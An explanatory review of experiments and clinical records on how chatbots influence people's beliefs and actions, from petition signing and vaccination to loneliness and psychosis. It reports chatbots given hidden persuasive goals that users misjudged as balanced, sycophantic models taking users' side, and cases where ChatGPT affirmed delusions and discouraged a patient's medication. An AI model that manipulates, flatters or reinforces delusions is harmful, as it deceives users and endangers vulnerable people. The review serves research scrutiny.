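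The number of manipulative sentences a chatbot writes does not measure how much it distorts behaviour. A manipulative cue does not change the decision of someone who sees through it or would have chosen the same way without it. It may even backfire, as when a heavy-handed guilt trip puts someone off.

A change in behaviour also does not prove that manipulation caused it. In the policy experiments, the hidden-goal chatbot raised petition signing by five points compared with the cards, even though 91% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Ordinary arguments may explain the increase, since Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their opinion experiments that factual claims were more persuasive than psychological techniques. An investigator who knew only that people had signed after talking to a chatbot told to manipulate might wrongly attribute every signature to manipulation.

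The comparison does not cleanly separate manipulation from honest argument, though. At a rate of 8.8% per reply, more than a third of people would have met at least one cue within five replies if cues fell at random. Both chatbots also hid their goals, whereas Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires the persuader to be open about them.

The participants' ratings suggest that the concealment worked. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who discussed policy with the hidden-goal chatbot gave an average rating of 3.7 to the statement that it had offered a balanced and objective perspective. Those who discussed funds gave 3.8 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The chatbot was actually arguing for whichever side the researchers had assigned. Under the European Commission's definition, making an informed decision includes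 understanding how an AI system may affect one's behaviour, and many of these people seem to have misunderstood how this one might affect theirs. The ratings don't establish whether they would have chosen differently had they known. A third chatbot that made the same case but announced its goal at the start would have tested this.

### Which cues worked

The team also looked at whether people changed more when a conversation contained a particular cue. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs if the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

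These are only correlations, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's instructions and not the cues in each conversation. A chatbot may resort to fear or guilt when a user resists, in which case the user's stubbornness explains both the cue and the failure to persuade. A user who already distrusts the newspapers may prompt the chatbot to call them unreliable, and may also be easy to convince on that policy. King wrote that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but that this needs more research. The correlations support that only for changes of belief, and the study did not test whether those changes were harmful.

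The cues are also hard to identify. The AI judge was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by experts, but on a deliberately difficult set of replies it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the difficult replies agreed with the AI judge more than with the ordinary raters, though their agreement with the judge was still only a little better than chance. Such errors tend to weaken correlations between cues and outcomes, so some real associations may have gone unnoticed.

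### Invented products and real decisions

The funds, supplements and non-profits did not exist, and nobody invested or donated anything. Participants learned this only at the end, so their choices were still informative. Giving up part of a bonus for a supplement is a costly decision for someone who believes the money is gone.

The use of an invented fund and non-profit matters more for how easily people could be persuaded. Participants knew the "Future Innovation Fund" only from a short description and what the chatbot told them. In the policy experiments, the software kept them in the browser window so that they could not look up the non-profit and discover that it was fake. Outside the laboratory, a person can search for a fund's name or ask a friend before investing. The largest sum at stake was also only a few pounds, and people may take more care over their savings. Such differences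 could make the effect larger or smaller, and King cautions that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Differences between countries

Outcomes differed between countries on all 12 measures. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in five of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment.

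Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. But their comparisons do not show that the chatbot affected Indians differently, because they pooled all three conditions, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions and give up part of a bonus in every condition. The policies and funds also varied by country. To test whether the chatbot's influence varied, the team would need to compare the difference between the chatbot and card conditions across countries.

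### Evaluations before release and later research

Google uses experiments like these to decide whether a model is safe to release. A model reaches its threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the next version, reporting a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. It gives no figure for behaviour, although the threshold refers to both. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported no new manipulation experiment.

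Other tests measure what models write rather than what people do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things like radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini had become more willing. *CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several rounds of conversation, with a language model in place of the human user. This protects people from harm, but simulated users can give a misleading picture even of the chatbot's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without, more than twice the rates with real people. Results from one such test also may not carry over to another, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that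 the ranking of models by manipulativeness changed from task to task.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., October 2026) reports a small study that used a more suitable comparison. In the study, 120 people each completed 12 tasks with AI replies, some neutral and some manipulative but similar in meaning. The manipulative replies appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. On a "behavioural vulnerability" index from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.22 after neutral replies and 0.58 after appeals to authority.

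If the replies differed only in their framing, this design could isolate manipulation better than Google DeepMind's did. But the index adds together whether people complied, how well they calibrated their trust in the AI, and how emotional they felt. A participant who became anxious and then ignored the advice could score as more vulnerable, so a rise in the index does not show how much behaviour changed. The paper also gives two correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship between the intensity of manipulation and the index. Asif and colleagues already measured compliance, and reporting it separately would show whether manipulative wording changed what people did.

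## Trials that followed people after the chat: advice, vaccination and companionship

In the petition and manipulation experiments, people acted within minutes of the conversation, usually on the same screen. Other researchers followed up with participants days or weeks later to find out what they did in their own lives.

### Following a chatbot's advice

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned most people to discuss that subject with one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in how much their instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for concrete steps, and whether the chatbot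 could see the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked about hobbies instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where GPT-4o had also made suggestions.

Neither figure is the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed, because people can follow advice to do something they already planned to do. For example, a participant might tell the chatbot that her workload is making her ill, and it might suggest that she ask her manager for a meeting. Two weeks later, she could have had the meeting and truthfully report following the advice, even if she had drafted the email asking for it before the study began.

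The hobby group can't show how many people were like Priya. Its members received different advice, such as trying a new board game, so the 16-point gap is the difference in how often people follow two kinds of suggestion. A better test would have asked everyone what they had done about the problem they started with, whether or not they had discussed it. The hobby group could have answered that too, because its members had also chosen a topic and answered the questions about it.

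Participants may also have misremembered what they did or given answers they thought the researchers wanted, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. "Following" advice could mean anything from going to bed early once to changing careers.

The comparison between versions of the chatbot is fairer, because it involves people with similar problems. Of those whose chatbot had their personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the rest. The details may have made the advice more useful, but they may also have helped the chatbot suggest things people were going to do anyway.

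Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not become more cautious about following AI advice when more is at stake, and this was their greatest concern. An AI model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and people reported following more than 60% of the weightier ones. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. But this lack of extra caution would be a failing only if the weightier advice was less trustworthy. For example, reporting a violent partner is a high-stakes decision, but a woman who does so on a chatbot's advice is not showing poor judgement by following it.

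The advice in this trial was probably better than usual. A second AI model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether people would follow bad advice. *Tailored to you*, a later Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This suggests people weigh the reasons a chatbot gives them.

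If Priya would not have asked for the meeting without the chatbot, it influenced her behaviour. But a compliance rate cannot show whether it did so by impairing her judgement, because she would still report following the advice if the chatbot had falsely told her that the law required her employer to cut her hours within a week.

The trial did not find that the advice left people better or worse off. Those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the chat, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people got markedly worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Without a comparison group, the chatbot could have appeared to cause the worsening in the advice groups.

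### Flattery and apologies

In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following a chatbot's advice when it flattered them. But they had not randomised flattery, and people who invite praise may also be more likely to take advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, did randomise it. They first checked how common such flattery is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, 11 AI models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

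The team then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read either a sycophantic reply, which took their side, or a reply that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

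| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Effect of sycophancy, imagined quarrel | Effect of sycophancy, real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (95% interval 1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Cheng and colleagues describe the results as showing that sycophantic AI can shape users' behaviour, but the first outcome is a judgement and the second an intention, and they did not check whether anyone apologised. Changes in intention usually produce smaller changes in behaviour, and the effect on intention was already modest when people discussed their own lives. The researchers also asked participants for relatively minor past conflicts, some of which may have been long over.

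Each experiment compared two kinds of reply and had no group that received neither. The gap could have arisen because flattery made people more stubborn, because candour made them more conciliatory, or both. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who consult a sycophantic chatbot apologise less than they would if they consulted nobody.

Even so, these experiments come closer to testing impaired judgement than the advice trial does. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view, which is relevant to deciding whether to apologise. But no fact settles who was right. In the imagined quarrels, the Reddit vote gave a rough standard. For the real ones, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

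People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to. Sycophancy changed people's judgements here, but Frantzi and colleagues found no such link in conversations about feminism. The results may differ because the conversations here concerned the user's own conduct.

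### A vaccine that parents had to arrange

Unlike self-reports, vaccination records don't depend on people remembering accurately or on whether they give a polite answer. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot with Chinese parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, and families in the study areas had to pay for it themselves. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and used a database that public health experts had checked.

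The researchers randomised school classes rather than individual parents (a cluster-randomised trial). Parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, and parents in another 90 received only the usual local vaccine promotion. If each class had included both groups, parents with the chatbot could easily have told the others what they learned.

Randomising classes makes the results less precise, because parents in the same class tend to resemble each other and each one adds less new information than a stranger would. Researchers calculate the loss as a design effect:

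1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the average number of parents per class, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between classes. With about 15 parents per class and an ICC of 0.113, the design effect is about 2.6. The 2,671 parents in the analysis therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 independent observations.

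| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot classes (1,294 parents) | Other classes (1,377 parents) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | Official records |
| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | Parents' reports |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% | Parents' reports |
| Willing to vaccinate | 70.9%, from 74.3% before | 68.1%, from 72.1% before | Parents' reports |
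| Score on ten statements about HPV | 7.1, from 6.3 before | 6.2, from 6.1 before | Test |

In the chatbot classes, 7.1% of parents had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other classes, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. Most of that difference comes from appointments, which parents reported themselves and might have exaggerated out of gratitude. Exaggeration would not explain the difference in officially recorded vaccinations, of which there were 17 in the chatbot classes and one in the others.

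The result partly answers a doubt left by the petition experiments, where the form was already on the screen. These parents had to find a clinic, pay for the vaccine and take their daughters there. Cost and supply still stopped many of them. The version most parents preferred cost about $183 a dose and often had a waiting list of six months or more, which may be why many consulted a professional but few went further.

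The change in parents' willingness to vaccinate did not differ detectably between the two groups. About seven in ten parents in each group were already willing, and the chatbot may mainly have helped some of them to act, much as the petition chatbots mobilised existing supporters.

Parents in the trial who had the chatbot also became better at answering questions about HPV and recognising false rumours. Better knowledge should help people make informed decisions, so the chatbot seems to have influenced behaviour without distorting it.

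The chatbot may not have caused the whole effect. Study coordinators sent parents in the chatbot classes a link to it every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have increased interest in the vaccine by themselves. Sending the other parents links to a leaflet just as often would have separated the effect of the chatbot from that of the reminders.

Hou and colleagues also compared parents by how much they used the chatbot. Among the most engaged users, 11.7% vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 5.5% of the others. This difference doesn't show that more conversation leads to more vaccination, because the researchers randomised access to the chatbot, not how much parents used it. A mother who has nearly decided to vaccinate her daughter has more reason to come back with questions about prices and clinics.

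### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The same distinction matters for claims that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, which is a possible harm, and socialising with other people, which is behaviour, as well as emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

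Neither the mode of chatting nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on all four.

Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but they chose how long to talk, for reasons that could also affect how lonely they were. Calling the whole study "a randomised trial" can hide this difference.

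An invented trial of 400 people shows how the two results can occur together. Half of them are lonely at the start, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Lonely people are more likely to have long chats. The voice version is also enjoyable enough to attract some people who aren't lonely into long chats. At the end, the researchers count the lonely people:

| Assigned version | Lonely among people with long chats | Lonely among people with short chats | Lonely in the whole group |
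|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 of 80 (75%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Voice | 80 of 140 (57%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The last column correctly shows that the version made no difference to loneliness. If the researchers instead pool the two versions and compare people by length of use, they find loneliness in 64% of those with long chats and 33% of those with short ones. Long chats then appear to nearly double the risk of loneliness, even though they have no effect on it.

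A subtler mistake is to compare voice with text among people who chatted for the same length of time. Among those with long chats, this makes voice seem protective, at 57% against 75%, because text attracted mainly lonely people into long chats while voice attracted a more mixed group. Length of use is determined after random assignment and may depend on the assignment, so holding it constant can undo the balance that randomisation created.

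OpenAI's companion paper on the real trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), makes this kind of comparison. It reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for how long they used the chatbot. The invented table shows how such a benefit could appear without any real effect, but it does not prove that this happened in the trial.

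Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start. In the invented trial, this would remove the false association completely, because initial loneliness is its only cause. But real people's lives also change during a study. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, they may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and a questionnaire from the first day would not record the breakup.

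In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, participants first answered questions about dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, after several days of using the chatbot. Someone whom the chatbot made dependent in that week would therefore look the same as someone who was prone to dependence before the study began.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks but socialised less. Both changes might have happened without ChatGPT, for example because of the season, or because people who join a study when lonely tend to feel better later.

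Heavier use has also been linked to a better outcome. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that over one week, people who sent a companion chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. The paper presents this result as exploratory, and it has the same weakness as the later finding about heavy use. People who enjoy a chatbot may both write to it more and feel better. Neither correlation shows what would happen if a particular person doubled or halved their use.

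Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to different daily limits. They could also encourage a random half of users to cut down, then compare everyone who was encouraged, including those who ignored it, with everyone who was not. The correlation in the four-week trial is a good reason to run such an experiment. It may also help companies notice users who are struggling, even if heavy use is not the cause.

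### Warmer chatbots and repeated use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They made five versions of an open model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

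People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They were about six points sadder when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale, than people with the relationship-avoiding versions, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to some addictions, in which people can come to want something more while liking it less.

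The team found no discernible benefit to people's social or emotional health after four weeks. It also ran a trial in which 1,506 other people from the same pool had only one conversation during the month. Comparing the two trials comes closer to testing the effect of repeated use than comparing people who chose to chat a lot with those who chose to chat a little.

In a five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, or one that had neither. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot, and views of its competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But everyone had the same number of conversations, so it is hard to separate the effect of repeated use from the passage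 of time, and answering the same questions for five days could account for some of the change.

Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who used sycophantic AI over a longer period became less satisfied with human interaction. This gives some support to the fear that a chatbot that always agrees with people makes their friends seem worse by comparison, although lower satisfaction doesn't show that people saw their friends less.

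### Do companion chatbots reduce loneliness?

Some trials suggest that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports a benefit after a week of use, but 23% of people in the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% in the control group. If the chatbot didn't help those who left, the results for the remaining users would overstate the benefit to the whole group. The researchers matched people in the two groups on demographic traits and repeated the analysis with the dropouts included. The second check is more useful, because demographic matching cannot correct for how much people liked the chatbot. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer study, in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months.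 How much of that difference the app caused depends on how similar the two groups were at the start.

Other trials have found no benefit and no clear harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so small effects in either direction remain possible. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. But the researchers did not randomise that perception, and people who want more company may be more likely both to see a chatbot as human and to think it has changed their lives.

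The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 296 first-term students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another new student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for both the chatbot and the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent similar numbers of messages to the chatbot and to each other, so the amount of messaging does not explain the difference.

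The same laboratory also surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who increased their chatbot use tended to feel slightly more isolated later, and people who became more isolated tended to use chatbots more later. The pattern fits a feedback loop, but Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, warned 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

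Folk thinks people may be talking to AI instead of to other people, whose company would have been more rewarding. In the two-week trial, a student who talked to the chatbot instead of texting a classmate missed most of the benefit of texting, even though the chatbot did not make her lonelier than she was when term began. Talking to the chatbot instead of writing in a journal caused no measurable loss.

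## Danish psychiatric records and the evidence on delusions

Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, is too rare and too serious to study in trials like these, so researchers have turned to hospital records. In February 2026 Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them.

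The most common harm was worsened delusions, which are false beliefs that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against them. Delusions can be terrifying, so making one worse is harmful in itself. But a worsened delusion is a change in belief, and many people with delusions never act on them.

### How the Danish team found its cases

The records came from the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which covers about 1.4 million people. Staff wrote more than ten million notes between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of "ChatGPT", which the team collected by asking ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

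Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes and judged whether chatbot use seemed to have contributed to the patient's symptoms. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The 38 cases are therefore two readers' interpretations of clinicians' notes on what patients said.

Delusions worsened in 11 of the 38 patients. In six cases, suicidal thoughts seemed to worsen or the patient asked a chatbot about methods of self-injury. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. The others included patients whose mania (a period of extreme energy and elevated mood) worsened, and patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who used chatbots compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts.

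These categories mix thoughts with behaviour. Counting calories is a behaviour, and it can be dangerous for someone who is already starving, but a worsened delusion or suicidal thought may not lead to any action. The counts do not show how many patients acted on a delusion that a chatbot had encouraged.

The team also recorded helpful uses. Petrova reports that 32 patients used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 used them for practical tasks. These counts don't establish that chatbots help more patients than they harm, because staff had no reason to record helpful and harmful uses equally often.

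### What the records cannot show

The study has no comparison group. Psychotic illnesses often get better and worse by themselves, so a man whose paranoia deepened while he was using ChatGPT might have got worse without it.

It also does not measure exposure to chatbots. Staff did not routinely ask about them, so the notes record chatbot use only for patients who happened to mention it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, reports that hardly any estimates exist of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health. If one in ten of the Danish patients used a chatbot for any purpose, there were 5,400 users, and the notes recorded chatbot use for about one in 43 of them.

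Nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many patients used chatbots. Dividing the 38 cases by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, and dividing them by the 126 patients with a relevant note gives 30%. If 5,400 patients had used chatbots, a number invented for illustration, the rate would be 0.7%. All three calculations also assume that the people who read the records found every harmed patient and that chatbots harmed all 38.

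Østergaard thinks the true number is much higher, and in Aarhus University's *New research* he calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He says part of the rise in such notes probably reflects greater awareness among staff. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the study does not establish causation, but he considers the evidence strong enough to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That is a reasonable position for a doctor, because warning patients does little harm even if the danger turns out to be small.

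### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, and his explanation relies on sycophancy. Suppose a man begins to suspect that the number plates on his street contain messages for him. If he tells a friend, the friend will probably look worried and change the subject. A sycophantic chatbot might call it a fascinating observation and suggest what the numbers could mean. The man returns with more number plates, and the chatbot builds on its earlier interpretations because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. By morning he has a detailed theory and has lost a night's sleep, which can itself make mania worse.

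Augustin and colleagues call this an amplification spiral, in which the chatbot picks up the user's language, tailors its replies to the user and agrees with them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that people with delusional disorders had never before had somebody who constantly reinforced them (Gioino, 2026, *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal*). *Folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions, is a partial precedent.

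Several case reports fit this account. Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs, and he acted on them by contacting several politicians. As his behaviour grew more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

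Doctors found no drug use, physical illness or family history of mental illness, which rules out some obvious alternatives. But bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, so the lack of an earlier manic episode doesn't show that the chatbot caused this one. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion as it develops, but not that the man would have stayed well without the chatbot.

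### A patient who refused his medication

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to GPT-4o about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. Shah and Morrin had a transcript of the conversation, in which the chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed."

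When emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, the seriously ill patient declined it and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it. The case therefore involves a refusal of treatment as well as a worsened belief.

Even so, he might have refused without it, because people in a manic state often don't think they are ill. He accepted olanzapine once he was on the ward, but weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, he again failed to take it as prescribed. This suggests he had reasons of his own, although by then he was less ill and doctors judged him capable of deciding.

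The same chatbot that flattered him also sensibly told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Marek's chatbot did neither. Nobody can tell from the transcript whether the flattery or the advice had more effect on what he did.

Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Other cases also have possible causes besides the chatbot. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she had been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur,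 but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept for a week.

### Rival explanations

Reverse causation could explain some of these cases. Mania makes people talkative, sleepless and full of ideas, and a chatbot is available at any hour, so sending it thousands of messages may be a symptom of the mania, like the showers in Sarma's example.

Another possibility is that the person would have become ill anyway and the chatbot only supplied the content of the delusions. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also notes that delusions often reflect a society's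 wider themes.

American hospital records support this explanation for some patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients with delusions about AI whose notes did not mention any chatbot use. Some may have used one without telling their doctors, but a person can have a delusion about AI without using a chatbot.

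The subject of a delusion can still affect what a person does. Suppose the Danish student would have become manic anyway. Without ChatGPT, he might have believed he was a great composer and written a symphony instead of contacting politicians. A chatbot that did nothing to cause a man's psychosis could also persuade him that he doesn't need his pills. A chatbot could therefore cause a harmful act without causing the illness, and a study that counted only new cases of psychosis would miss that harm.

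Selective recording may also make the problem look larger than it is. A clinician is more likely to record that a patient thinks ChatGPT is a god than that he uses it to plan meals. News coverage is even more selective, and Chung and colleagues found that it concentrates on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said that news reports had led him to expect a wave of patients at his Boston clinic, but it never came. However, a small increase could go unnoticed in a single clinic.

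These accounts can all be true at once. A man in the early stages of mania may turn to a chatbot because he is ill, get worse because its replies affirm his delusion, and be described in the medical literature because the delusion is unusual.

### Ninety thousand deaths without any effect

Suicide statistics give an idea of how many deaths among chatbot users could be coincidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that average rate, the expected number of deaths in a year is

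1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000.

That is about 250 deaths a day even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. The real figure would depend on users' ages and countries, but it would still be very large. If one in ten of those who died had recently told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, 9,000 families a year could find such a conversation.

Now suppose chatbots prevent one suicide in 20. The total falls to 85,500, and reporters can still find thousands of distressing conversations. If chatbots instead increase suicides by 5%, the total rises to 94,500, and the conversations reporters find may look much the same. We can't tell from a list of deaths which of these is happening, even though they differ by 9,000 deaths a year.

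A list of people who say a chatbot saved their life has the same weakness. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel told Gioino that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped people.

The calculation does not clear a chatbot in any particular case, such as one where a log shows that it encouraged someone to die.

### OpenAI's crisis figures

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. Bergson and colleagues quote its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put that 0.07% at 560,000 people. According to Gioino, OpenAI's statistics also implied that roughly 1.2 million people a week were discussing suicide with ChatGPT. That would be about 0.15% of 800 million users.

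These alarming numbers also need to be compared with the rate of illness in the general population. The WHO estimates that schizophrenia affects about 0.3% of people. If ChatGPT's users resemble the world's population, about 2.4 million of them have schizophrenia, more than four times the 560,000 who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Many people with schizophrenia are well in a given week, and some may not use chatbots, so the 2.4 million figure doesn't predict how many users OpenAI should have found with these signs. But OpenAI could have found 560,000 even if ChatGPT had made nobody ill.

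Automated detection can also mislead when a problem is rare, because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged seven healthy users in every 10,000 would produce an estimate of 0.07% even if no user was ill. When Moore and colleagues used a language model to search chat logs, it flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers confirmed only 82. Detectors also miss people who use euphemisms, so the true share could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

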